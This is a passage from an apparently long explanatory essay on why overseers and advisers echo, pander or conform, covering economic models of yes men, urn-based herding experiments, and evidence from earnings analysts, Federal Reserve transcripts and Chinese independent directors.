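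Compression alone does little harm, because a firm that knows the proportions can reverse it, as the boss in the earlier example could by doubling the report. It does harm when supervisors start looking for hints. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Prendergast and Topel (1993) listed the creation of yes men as one problem with monitoring supervisors directly, and argued that firms are likely to prefer indirect methods.

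One such method is to make less depend on the appraisal. The formula above implies that a supervisor has no reason to favour anyone if the appraisal does not affect pay. When workers do not mind risk, the firm in the model bases pay only on its own observation, even if that is the less accurate measure, and uses the supervisor's opinion only to decide which job suits the worker. Firms may also give extra weight to things a supervisor cannot distort, such as seniority.

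These conclusions hold only when favouritism hurts the firm. Supervisors in the model value power over their subordinates. If the firm can charge them for that power, for example by paying them lower wages, it may prefer to strengthen incentives and even commit to following appraisals it knows are wrong.

### Advisers who need a yes

Pandering is shading a report toward what the listener already favours. It can happen even when the listener has no secret opinion to guess and the adviser has no career at stake. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, consider an adviser who agrees with the listener about which option is best but, unlike the listener, always wants one of them to go ahead. A university department advising a dean on whom to hire may be in this position. Both want the best candidate, but the dean might prefer to hire no one and save the money.

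In the paper's example, project one is worth 1 or 7 and project two is worth 4 or 6, with each project's two values equally likely. Only the adviser knows the actual values. If the listener accepts a project, both parties gain its value. If not, the listener takes an outside option and the adviser gets nothing. Suppose the outside option is worth 5.2.

Suppose the adviser always recommended the better project. Project one is better only when it is worth 7, so the listener would accept it. Project two is better whenever project one is worth 1, but it would then be worth 5 on average, so the listener would reject it. An adviser who knew that project one was worth only 1 would therefore recommend it anyway, because 1 is better than nothing.

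In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, the adviser is honest except when the projects are worth 1 and 4, when he recommends the worse one, project one, a third of the time. Project two is therefore more likely to be worth 6 when it is recommended, which raises its average value in that case to 5.2. The listener is then indifferent and accepts it a quarter of the time. At that rate, an adviser facing values of 1 and 4 expects to gain 1 from either recommendation, so he has no reason to deviate.

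The adviser panders toward project one even though it is worth less on average than project two (4 against 5). Che and colleagues call project one "conditionally better-looking" because it looks better than project two would once the adviser has ranked it first. The conditionally better-looking option is often also the one that looks better beforehand. A candidate from a famous university may have both advantages, so the department recommends a lesser-known rival only when the rival is clearly stronger. This also helps the rival, because the dean would otherwise never believe the recommendation.

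The listener can still learn a good deal from the adviser. A recommendation of project two is always sincere, and a recommendation of project one is sincere six times in seven. But the listener's average gain is 5.75, compared with 6 if the adviser had made the choice. A better outside option can leave the listener worse off, because the adviser panders more to overcome it. As the outside option's value rises from 5 to 5.5, the listener's average gain falls from 6 to 5.5. Above 5.5, no recommendation is persuasive and the listener always takes the outside option.

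Che and colleagues found that when an adviser would pander, the listener does better to let the adviser decide than to ask for advice, provided the projects satisfy a condition on how their values vary. The listener can do better still by committing in advance to accept project one every time and project two a quarter of the time. The adviser then loses nothing by being honest, and the listener gains about 6.08 on average. In the general model, where projects can take any value within a range, the best rule reduces pandering but does not end it. The listener can achieve the same result by handing the decision to an intermediary who values the outside option more than the adviser does but less than the listener does.

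The principal may also do better without information that only compares the projects with each other, because that information encourages pandering and does not help the principal judge whether either project beats the outside option.

Delegation is of little use with an overseer whose job is to stop bad projects, because it removes the principal's power to refuse. It is also less attractive when the two parties disagree about which project is best.

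### Officials who need votes

Keeping a job that the listener controls matters more to a speaker than persuading the listener to accept one proposal. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, studied officials who know which of two actions is right but depend on voters who do not. The popular action is the one voters think is more likely to be right. Most officials share the voters' interests, while the others want the opposite, and voters cannot tell them apart. One decision comes before an election and another comes after it.

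If officials value staying in office more than choosing the action they prefer, they all choose the popular action, whatever they know, and voters re-elect anyone who does so. Observers therefore learn nothing from the choice about the official or about which action was right, just as they learn nothing from the overseers who echo in the earlier models.

Suppose that there are two decisions, one before an election and one after it, that the popular action is right 60% of the time, and that 80% of officials share the voters' interests. Referendums would get 1.2 decisions right on average. An elected official who panders gets 1.4 right, by following opinion before the election and their own judgement after it. An official who cannot be voted out, whom Maskin and Tirole call a "judge", gets 1.6 right. A judge does better than a referendum here only because officials are more likely to share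 the voters' interests than the popular action is to be right.

Elections help more when officials care less about office. They then choose the action they prefer, and voters can use the choice to judge them. In the example, the estimated chance that an official shares the voters' interests rises from 0.80 to 0.86 after a popular choice and falls to 0.73 after an unpopular one. Voters replace officials who make unpopular choices, including some who were right and shared the voters' interests. The average number of right decisions is 1.63.

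Elected officials also have less reason than judges to find out which action is right, because an official who intends to follow public opinion needs only a poll. Maskin and Tirole therefore favour unaccountable officials for technical decisions, especially where the results take a long time to appear. The drawback is that voters cannot remove a judge who works against them.

Faster feedback can reduce pandering without abolishing elections. Suppose that staying in office is worth twice as much to officials as choosing their preferred action. Universal pandering is then possible only if the chance that voters learn the right answer before the election is below 25%. If that chance is above 50%, even officials who do not share the voters' interests will choose the right action to keep their jobs.

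Independent evaluation boards can raise this chance by publishing detailed opinions on officials' performance. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that such boards should not be accountable to voters, because a board with its own reasons to pander would do little to expose pandering by others. Auditors paid by the firms they audit present the same problem.

### Advisers who fear sounding biased

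An honest adviser may also hold back a true opinion because a biased person would express the same one. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If the social scientist told a policymaker this, the policymaker would be more likely to think them racist and discount their advice on other subjects. The social scientist may therefore recommend affirmative action, even if they care only about the quality of the policymaker's decisions.

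Another of Morris's examples concerns an editor who suspects that a referee has an ideological bias in favour of a paper. Let half of all referees be unbiased, let their signals be right 75% of the time, and let biased referees always recommend acceptance. If the editor expects unbiased referees to report what they see, the estimated probability that this one is unbiased changes from 0.50 to:

- 0.43 if the referee recommends acceptance and the paper proves good
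- 0.20 if the referee recommends acceptance and the paper proves bad
- 1.00 if the referee recommends rejection, whatever the paper proves to be

Praising a good paper hurts the referee's reputation even after the praise has proved right, whereas in the reputational herding models being right always helped a person's reputation.

A referee who expects to advise the editor again must weigh this loss against the harm of a wrong decision now. In the example, if biased referees care equally about both decisions, the later one would have to matter about twelve times as much as the current one before an unbiased referee had reason to lie. Reputation therefore damages advice most on minor matters. If the later decision matters enough, the unbiased referee's reports become so unreliable that the editor learns nothing from them. Short of that point, reports still carry some information. The editor's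 estimates of quality are correct on average but less accurate in individual cases.

The fear of seeming biased can push an overseer toward objecting or approving, depending on which bias the principal suspects. An overseer who might be suspected of favoring the primary agent has a reason to object to sound work, while one who might be suspected of hostility has a reason to approve bad work. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take the "politically incorrect" position to protect their reputations.

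Morris's result depends on the adviser being unable to prove what they observed, the principal being unable to promise payment for accuracy, and everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If biased advisers are equally likely to lean either way, and there are only two possible signals, an unbiased adviser can report honestly.

A principal can also remove advisers' fear for their reputations by giving the next decision to someone who has not seen the earlier advice. But biased advisers would then have no reason to restrain themselves, and the new decision maker would not know whom to distrust. Keeping a record of past advice is therefore better if unbiased advisers would be honest anyway, while discarding it can be better if they would otherwise stay silent to protect their reputations.

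## Laboratory experiments on conformity and pay

The models predict that people will echo others when agreement pays, but not how many will do so or how much pay it takes. Experimenters can find out by giving people private signals of known reliability and changing only what they are paid for.

### Lines and urns

Much of this work is modeled on two designs. In the first, from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. The answer was obvious, but the people who spoke before the real subject were working for Asch and all gave the same wrong answer. Subjects often went along with it, though they earned nothing by agreeing. Some may have wanted to avoid standing out, while others may have begun to doubt their own eyes, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

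In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published an experiment that tested the cascade model directly. They chose one of two urns at random. Two-thirds of the balls in the first urn were of one kind, and two-thirds in the second were of the other. Each subject privately looked at one ball from the chosen urn, then announced a guess about which urn it was and earned money if the guess was correct. The ball was a private signal that was right two times in three. Later subjects heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the balls that earlier subjects had drawn.

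Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2007), in *Herding with and without payoff externalities*, compared Anderson and Holt's experiment with 11 later ones. In the original experiment, subjects made the choice that theory predicts in 92% of decisions, but many of those decisions were easy because the subject's own ball matched the earlier guesses. When theory predicted a guess against the subject's own ball, 73% of guesses went against it, so subjects did form cascades, but less often than theory predicts.

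### Same signals, different pay

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, kept the signals and public guesses from Anderson and Holt's experiment but compared three payment rules. Under the first, which Anderson and Holt had also used, subjects earned money if their own guess was right. Under the second, they earned money if most of the group's guesses were right. Under the third, matching the majority paid more than being right. Hung and Plott based the third rule on proceedings in which people have a reason to write reports that conform to those of others.

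Hung and Plott saw cascades when they paid subjects for their own correct guesses, as Anderson and Holt had. Cascades became much rarer when pay depended on the majority being correct. They were substantial again when subjects earned the most by matching the majority.

An example shows why the second rule has this effect. Suppose five people guess in turn between urns A and B. The first two say A, and the third, Carol, draws a ball that points to B. Assume the other four follow their own signals. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of A, as in the earlier cascade example.

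If Carol says A, urn A has three votes out of five and must win, so the majority is right with probability 2/3. If she says B, urn A still wins unless both remaining people draw balls pointing to B. The chance of that is 1/9 if the urn is A and 4/9 if it is B. The probability that the majority is right is therefore

2/3 × 8/9 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 20/27, or 74%

Carol's report changes the majority result only when the last two people both say B. Then three of the five signals point to B, so B is the better answer. She can therefore safely report what she saw. The table gives her chance of being paid under each rule. It omits the smaller reward for accuracy that Hung and Plott kept in the third rule.

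| What earns the money | Carol echoes and says A | Carol reports her signal and says B |
|---|---|---|
| Her own guess is right | 67% | 33% |
| The majority is right | 67% | 74% |
| Her guess matches the majority | 100% | 22% |

The bottom right figure is too favorable, because the last two people would also have a reason to echo if matching paid. Majority pay makes honest reporting worthwhile as long as people expect it from each other. But if Carol expected the last two people to say A whatever they drew, her report could not affect the outcome, and she would have no reason to prefer honesty.

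The benefit of people reporting their own signals grows with the size of the group. If 11 people all do so, the majority is right 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for a cascade.

A blog post, *information cascades revisited* (2012), takes the idea further by proposing to pay everyone solely for the accuracy of the last person's guess. Everyone else would then do best to ignore the earlier guesses and report their own judgement, leaving the last person to combine them. An organisation could approximate this by rewarding its overseers when the principal's final decision turns out well. However, both this scheme and Hung and Plott's majority rule require someone to eventually learn the right answer. Paying for matching is easier to run because the principal never has to learn it.

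### A bonus for every match

Drehmann and colleagues tested a different form of agreement pay in an internet experiment with more than 2,400 participants. People, usually in groups of 20, chose in turn between two investments, only one of which would succeed. Investment A had a 55% chance of succeeding, and everyone received a private tip that was right 60% of the time. A correct choice earned 10 tokens, each a ticket in a lottery for cash prizes.

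In some groups, participants also received a bonus for every other member who made the same choice, whether before or after them. With a bonus of one token, agreeing with all 19 others paid 19 tokens, almost twice the reward for being right. The table compares these groups with groups that had no bonus. A run is an unbroken string of identical choices, so fewer runs mean more uniform behaviour.

| | No bonus | 0.4 tokens per match | 1 token per match |
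|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of runs in a group of 20 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Correlation between the leader after 2 choices and the final majority | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Correlation between the leader after 5 choices and the final majority | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

With the larger bonus, the first two people largely determined what the other 18 did. Only six groups played for that bonus and 12 for the smaller one, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is what theory predicts.

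In ten of the 18 bonus groups, at least 16 of the 20 choices fitted a rule of copying the first person. In seven of those ten, the choices fitted a rule of always choosing A, the initial favourite, equally well. If everyone follows the second rule, the group has reached an uninformative equilibrium. This is a stable outcome in which everyone gives the same report whatever they saw, so a principal would learn nothing from 20 unanimous recommendations.

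Another version paid the bonus only for agreement from people who chose later. Behaviour did not differ significantly from behaviour without a bonus, although early choosers could have earned more by starting a trend. Drehmann and colleagues conclude that participants considered the choices they could already see but not those still to come. If overseers are similar, a first verdict they can see will influence them more than their guesses about later verdicts.

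Charging people for agreement distorted their choices too. When participants had to pay 0.4 tokens for each earlier person who had made the same choice, 27% of groups ended in an exact tie, compared with 9% of ordinary groups. People switched sides to avoid the majority, and those choices were no more informative than conforming ones.

In one version, where participants could see how much their predecessors had earned in two earlier, unrelated rounds, they also leaned towards the choice of the highest earner. This made some sense, because the highest earners were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for participants on average, although in theory those earnings should have been irrelevant.

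### When everyone knows the answer

In an urn experiment, a participant who repeats other people's answers may be making a reasonable guess. Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024), in *Truth by Consensus*, ruled out that explanation by showing everyone the truth. They were interested in decentralised financial systems, where an automatic contract may depend on a real event but no trusted authority records whether it happened.

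Camera and colleagues ran sessions with 15 subjects each. In every round, everyone saw the same picture of one side of a coin and then privately reported heads or tails. The majority's report became the official record and determined what people earned, even if it was false. Each session had three parts of 16 rounds. In the first part, everyone's financial interests coincided. In the second, they diverged, and in the third, subjects could also earn a small reward for reporting the same side as the majority.

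When most of the group stood to gain from a false record, the majority reported the truth between 0% and 25% of the time. The small reward for matching led to significantly more false reports and more false records. People in the minority also reported falsely, about 60% of the time when going along with the majority's lie could earn them only $1 and about 80% of the time when a lie could earn them $5.

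This result is much worse than research on individual honesty would suggest. Camera and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 40% of people lied about a private die roll to earn more. If 15 witnesses each lied independently 40% of the time, a majority would still tell the truth 79% of the time. But witnesses who share an interest in the same lie do not make independent errors, and adding more of them does not help.

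With a reward for matching, the witnesses' task became predicting other people's reports, much like Keynes's beauty contest. An honest witness who expected the others to lie had to give up the reward to tell the truth. Camera and colleagues argue that self-interested witnesses will report truthfully only if they do not care what the record contains, and that such systems need trusted, impartial observers. Their subjects were more honest than pure self-interest would imply, but not enough to make the record reliable.

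Paying subjects according to the majority's answer had very different effects in the two laboratories. Hung and Plott knew which urn they had used and paid only if the majority named it correctly, so subjects gained by pooling what they knew. In the experiment by Camera and colleagues, whatever the majority chose counted as true, which meant subjects could gain by agreeing on a convenient answer.

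### Without agreement pay, people follow too little

Most urn experiments pay only for one's own accuracy. Weizsäcker pooled 13 of them in *Do we follow others when we should?* (2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) to see how well people learn from each other. Subjects should contradict their own signal whenever the odds that it is wrong exceed 1 to 1, but the average subject did so only when those odds exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, subjects earned only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

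Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argued that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated the problem. The method estimated the value of following others from the results of each experiment, including how often the signals were right. In a small sample, signals that are right two times in three on average may be wrong unusually often by chance. Subjects knew the true reliability but could not know when this had happened, so the method could count a sensible choice as a mistake.

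To show how much this mattered, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated that players who judged the odds correctly but made occasional slips would choose correctly 88% of the time when following others was the more profitable choice. Weizsäcker's method would put the figure at 61%.

They then reanalysed the real data, using the true reliability of the signals and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. When following others paid more, subjects did so 60% of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's figure of 44%, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned. When their own signal was the better guide, they chose correctly 92% of the time and earned 93% of what the best choice would have earned. The average subject abandoned their own signal when the odds against it reached about 1.6 to 1.

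Both analyses find that people put too much weight on their own evidence, and differ only on how much. The pure cascade model therefore overstates how readily people copy each other for information alone. This reluctance to copy also limits the herd externality that Banerjee described, because a subject who sticks to a contrary signal reveals it to everyone who chooses later. A principal who wants an independent second opinion may prefer an overseer who puts too much weight on their own evidence to one who weighs the first verdict perfectly.

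People do not always underreact to others. Weizsäcker's web appendix shows that when all earlier choices agreed, early subjects mostly followed their own signals, but later ones learned from the others fairly quickly. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) found that a run of identical guesses can mislead even people with excellent evidence of their own.

In one experiment, seven subjects made public guesses using signals that were right two times in three. Other subjects saw these guesses and then guessed privately, using signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. A row of identical public guesses, however long, contained no more information than about two of the public guessers' signals, or odds of roughly 4 to 1. A signal that is right 86% of the time gives odds of 6 to 1. Subjects who had one should therefore always have followed it, but on average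 they joined the public majority once it led by four or more guesses. They would have earned more if they had never seen the public guesses.

Nobody else saw these subjects' guesses, and they earned nothing by conforming, so neither reputation nor pay for agreement explains the mistake. March and Ziegelmeyer trace it to faulty reasoning about probabilities and about what each guess revealed. Subjects with the weakest signals made the opposite error of relying on them too much. Subjects also differed widely from one another, dividing almost equally into successful learners, conformists and dissenters. In a follow-up, 34% of subjects were conformists when the public guesses came from people, and 44% were when they knew the guesses came from a computer following the rational strategy.

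The overseer with the best evidence may therefore be the one who loses most by seeing a long list of earlier approvals.

### How a second opinion changes the first

An overseer can also affect what the primary agent says in the first place. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, studied primary advisers with a financial reason to mislead their clients. In one of their examples, a doctor recommends a drug to a patient and also consults for the company that makes it. The usual remedy is to ask another doctor with no such connection.

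Sah and Loewenstein expected the remedy of a second opinion to affect biased advisers in two opposite ways. An adviser may become more careful, for fear of being exposed or losing the client. But the adviser may also take the second opinion as a sign of distrust, see the relationship as purely commercial, and feel freer to pursue profit.

In the first of the four experiments, the primary adviser knew the true value of the quantity on which the client needed advice, so any bias was deliberate. The second adviser had no conflict of interest but knew less. Primary advisers who knew about the second adviser gave more biased advice. In the second experiment, clients had to pay for the second opinion, so they might well go without it, but primary advisers still gave more biased advice when it was available.

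The third experiment varied how much the second adviser knew and how much it cost to ask. Bias rose when primary advisers knew the second opinion was poor, and fell when they knew it was good and easy to obtain. The fourth introduced economic costs for giving biased advice, and concern about losing future business also reduced bias.

Paying overseers for agreement can do damage twice, because an overseer known to echo gives a poor second opinion and the primary agent may become less careful by relying on it. The overseer in the first section who echoed half the time let through six of 10 errors. If the primary agent relied on this weak check and made 17 errors instead of 10, about 10 would get through, as many as with no overseer and a primary agent taking the usual care.

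### Stakes, students and artificial signals

The sums of money in these experiments are small compared with the loss of a client or promotion. Within the range tested, though, larger rewards produced more conformity, both with token bonuses and with payments of $1 and $5 for a false report. These experiments do not show how people behave when a whole career is at stake, or when they could lose a professional licence for a dishonest report.

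Students are the usual subjects, and professionals might behave differently. Drehmann and colleagues had 267 McKinsey consultants play the version without a bonus. The consultants followed their own tips 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the general participants. When theory called for a choice against their own tip, they made it only 16% of the time, compared with 34% for the general participants. The consultants played in smaller groups and knew that the others were also consultants, so profession may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that professionals are natural conformists, and if they conform at work, their incentives there may be the reason.

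A ball drawn from an urn is much simpler evidence than a set of accounts or a mammogram. Experimenters tell subjects exactly how reliable it is and ensure that one person's errors are unrelated to another's. Even so, small complications confuse people. When two options, A and B, were equally likely at the start, 88% of the first people to choose followed a tip for B. When A began with a 55% chance, only 54% followed that tip, although doing so was still correct. Overseers outside the laboratory must usually judge for themselves how reliable their evidence is, so they could make larger errors when weighing it against a colleague's verdict, giving it either too much or too little weight.

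Subjects in the urn experiments also receive their signals without having to study a case, which leaves out the effort that the firm in Prendergast's model was paying for. Reputation is mostly missing too. Participants in the internet experiment finished in about 15 minutes, and nobody used their choices to decide whether to rehire them.

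## Evidence from analysts, central bankers, directors and auditors

Unlike the laboratory subjects, professionals have an employer or client who reads their reports and then decides whether to keep them on. Their records can show whether agreement is rewarded when a livelihood depends on it. They are harder to interpret than an experiment, because researchers don't know what an analyst or a director privately believed. Researchers have to infer echoing from how far people's stated views differed from those of others and what happened to them afterwards.

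### Analysts who stray from the consensus

Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast the earnings of listed companies. Managers often give their own projections first, and investors look to the analyst for a second judgement. Several analysts usually cover the same company, and the average of their forecasts is the consensus. An analyst can therefore echo either the company or the other analysts. The company later announces its actual earnings, so employers can measure how accurate an analyst was, which they can't do for many other kinds of overseer.

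Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested whether herding varies with career concerns, as the reputational models predict. They found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, with accuracy held constant, after bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus.

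Suppose the consensus forecast for a company is $1.10 a share and actual earnings are $1.00. One analyst forecast $1.08 and another $0.92. Both were wrong by eight cents, but the second was also 18 cents below the consensus. A newcomer who regularly made forecasts like the second was in more danger than one who stayed near the consensus.

Inexperienced analysts accordingly stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early and revised their forecasts more often. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, note that other researchers had found similar results for mutual fund managers and macroeconomic forecasters.

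Staying near the consensus is weak evidence of echoing on its own, because a newcomer who knows little about a company should rely heavily on what others think, even with no career at stake. The job losses are stronger evidence, because they differ between people with equally accurate records. But a short record measures accuracy poorly, and an employer might reasonably take a forecast far from the consensus as a further sign of weak ability, in which case the newcomer would still do better to echo.

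Marcelino's master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), repeated the test on American data from 1983 to 2013. Bold analysts were again more likely to lose their jobs, and experience again gave some protection, but the effects were smaller. They weakened further after 2003, when regulators and the largest investment firms agreed on measures against conflicts of interest. Marcelino could not observe dismissals directly, and counted analysts as having lost their jobs when their forecasts stopped appearing in the database. About 345 analysts a year were counted this way, some of whom may have retired or found better work.

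### Rewards for optimism

Hong and Kubik examined which forecasts helped an analyst's career. Their data covered 12,336 analysts who worked at 619 brokerage houses and forecast the earnings of 8,441 companies between 1983 and 2000. They could not see what analysts earned, so they tracked moves between high-status houses, such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, and less prestigious ones.

Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, the optimists, who often forecast above the consensus, were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. These percentages are relative differences in small probabilities. Marcelino, who treated any house with at least 25 analysts as high-status, counted only about 33 moves up and 29 down a year.

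A brokerage house can profit from optimistic forecasts because they attract buyers, who pay trading commissions, and because they please companies that might hire the house as their investment bank. Hong and Kubik found support for the investment banking motive among analysts who covered stocks that their house had underwritten, meaning that it had managed the sale of the company's shares. For these analysts, a move down depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less for careers during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the ten years before it, and there is slightly weaker evidence that optimism mattered more.

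Brokerage houses applied similar standards when choosing which of their own analysts would cover the most important companies, although the effects were smaller. Hong and Kubik also recount a well-known case from the press. Merrill Lynch's technology analyst, Jonathan Cohen, used valuation models and could not go along with managers' figures. After he left, the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them.

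Analysts therefore risk more by forecasting below the consensus than above it. Either forecast sets them apart from other analysts, but a higher one moves them towards the company's managers, who may have business to award, while a lower one risks offending those managers. Analysts also have some incentive to be accurate, because each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers to vote for the best analysts, and the winners earn large rewards. Analysts lobby for votes, but skill in forecasting and choosing stocks is among the main criteria.

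### Whether analysts herd at all

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, which is not what one might expect if employers punish boldness. They classified a revised forecast as bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and as herding otherwise. With a consensus of $1.00 and a previous forecast of $0.95, a revision to $1.05 is bold, while a revision to $0.98 is herding.

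Bold forecasts were more accurate. Forecast errors were also more strongly linked to the revision when analysts herded, which suggests that herding analysts had left out part of what they knew. However, analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a large brokerage or followed fewer industries. The comparison is therefore partly between better and worse analysts, and does not show that a timid newcomer would forecast better by being bold. If brokerages dismiss newcomers who are bold without good reason, the remaining bold analysts will also look better than the original group did.

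*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) poses a more basic challenge. Analysts who read the same news will make similar forecasts even if they don't herd, so the paper tests for herding by checking whether actual earnings fall above or below the forecast.

Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst privately thinks earnings are equally likely to be above or below $1.10. An honest forecast of $1.10 will prove too high half the time. An analyst who herds might forecast $1.05, which will prove too high less than half the time, while one who anti-herds might forecast $1.20, which will prove too high more than half the time. The test averages the rate at which forecasts above the consensus prove too high and the rate at which forecasts below it prove too low. The average should be 50% if analysts are honest, lower if they herd and higher if they anti-herd.

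Averaging the two rates guards against distortion from unforeseen shocks. If a sudden slump lowers earnings throughout an industry, forecasts above the consensus might be too high 70% of the time and those below it too low only 30% of the time, but the average would still be 50%.

Bernhardt and colleagues found anti-herding, meaning that analysts tended to move further from the consensus than their evidence justified, as some models of experts who know their own ability predict. This conflicts less with the results on newcomers than it seems to, because Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, while Bernhardt and colleagues compared forecasts with what an honest analyst would have said. Newcomers could exaggerate less than veterans even if analysts as a whole exaggerated.

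Later work has not settled the matter. Clements (2017), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, showed that typical tests can indicate herding where there is none, because several other kinds of behaviour produce the same pattern of disagreement. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* instead relies on the number of forecasters rather than the accuracy of each forecast. In its model, as the number of forecasters falls, forecasts spread out if each forecaster wants to be near the others and bunch together if each wants to stand apart. The paper tests this using mergers between brokerage houses, which change the number of analysts for reasons that have little to do with any one company's prospects. The results strongly supported an incentive to herd.

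There is thus stronger evidence that overseers are pulled towards the consensus than that this pull outweighs the pull away from it. The evidence on careers may be more useful to a principal, because it shows who has most to lose by dissenting.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Analysts publish all their forecasts, but members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve, used to believe that almost nobody outside the room would read what they said. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chair, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and that the transcripts were in the archives. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and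 to publish all future ones after five years.

Greenspan had warned Congress that people would stop voicing half-formed but valuable ideas if they expected publication, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could check this by comparing what members said before and after they knew about the transcripts. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage did so in 2008 and found that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chair.

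Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, asked whether publication also made members work harder. The chair and colleagues had always heard every word, so publication mattered because it added an outside audience, including politicians, financial firms and possible future employers. Because publication came five years later, members could hardly use their remarks to influence the markets, so reputation was the main reason to change what they said.

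Holmstrom's model suggests who should respond most. Observers combine what they already know about a member with what they learn from the next meeting. The weight they give to that meeting is

*h* / (*k* + *h*)

where *k* measures how much they know already and *h* how much the meeting reveals. Suppose *k* is 2 for a newcomer and 20 for a veteran, and publication doubles *h* from 1 to 2. The weight rises from 0.33 to 0.50 for the newcomer, but only from 0.05 to 0.09 for the veteran. The newcomer has more to gain by preparing well and more to lose by a foolish remark.

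Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member spoke and sorted the words into topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together without a preset list of topics. After 1993, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more concerned with numbers.

The economy also changed after 1993, which changed what members had to discuss. Hansen and colleagues therefore tested whether inexperienced members changed more than experienced ones at the same meetings. This comparison excludes the effect of any event that affected everyone equally. They also separated the two parts of each meeting that bear on interest rates. Members first discuss the state of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks, and then debate what to do, which requires more improvisation.

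| Part of the meeting | How inexperienced members changed relative to experienced ones |
|---|---|
| Discussion of the economy | Used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics |
| Debate on policy | Interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language of dissent |

Newcomers therefore seem to have prepared more and conformed more. To weigh these effects against each other, Hansen and colleagues built a measure of influence similar to PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It tracks whether other members later discuss the topics that one member raises. Inexperienced members became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that the newcomers' remarks had become more informative, and that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

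This is good evidence that publication did more than silence people, but weaker evidence that it improved decisions, because a committee can take up a newcomer's topic and still never hear the objection that would have changed its mind. The comparison would also miss any effect that newcomers and veterans shared, such as an equal increase in reluctance to contradict Greenspan.

### Directors who say no

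In China, public disclosure seems to have encouraged independent directors to dissent. Since mid-2003, they have had to make up at least a third of the board of every listed company. Their job is to protect shareholders from managers and any controlling shareholder. Companies must publish the directors' opinions on important matters such as loans to affiliated firms and executive pay. Boards elsewhere rarely disclose who objected to what.

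Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied individual votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors on the same board voting on the same proposal, so a bad proposal or a badly run company cannot explain why one director objected and another did not. Directors with stronger career concerns, judged by their age and the value of their reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later obtained more seats on other boards and were less likely to face regulatory sanctions.

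This reverses the simplest prediction from the theory of reputational herding. One reason may be that observers doubted the directors' independence. After a series of scandals in the late 1990s, critics dismissed independent directors as "flower vases", there only for decoration. A director suspected of favouring managers may be able to prove independence by voting no, just as Morris's referee, whom the editor suspects of favouring papers, can do so by recommending rejection. Outsiders judged members of the Federal Reserve's committee, by contrast, on their expertise, and a lone objection that turned out to be wrong could damage a member's reputation for it.

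Chinese law also rewards dissent more directly. Directors can be liable for a board resolution that breaks the law, but those who put an objection in the minutes may escape liability. The regulator punished directors and senior executives of Xinjiang Tunhe for a false statement in the company's 2003 annual report, but spared an independent director who had objected at board meetings in April 2004.

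### Who controls the next appointment

In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion about careers. They examined 10,142 published opinions from 2005 to 2010, and only 138 (1.4%) were not clean approvals. The objections most often concerned loan guarantees.

Investors appeared to value directors who objected. Over three days, shares in the company that received the objection fell by about 1.0% on average, presumably because the objection revealed a problem. Shares in other companies with the same director on their boards rose by 0.3%. After allowing for other differences, Du and colleagues estimated the benefit to those companies at about 1.5% of their value.

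The directors themselves lost board seats. The 294 who had issued such opinions held an average of 1.59 seats in the year they objected and 1.02 two years later, and the share with more than one seat fell from 34% to 23%. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, since an independent director in China may serve a company for no more than six years. But Du and colleagues found that dissenters lost more seats overall and gained fewer new ones than directors who had given clean opinions.

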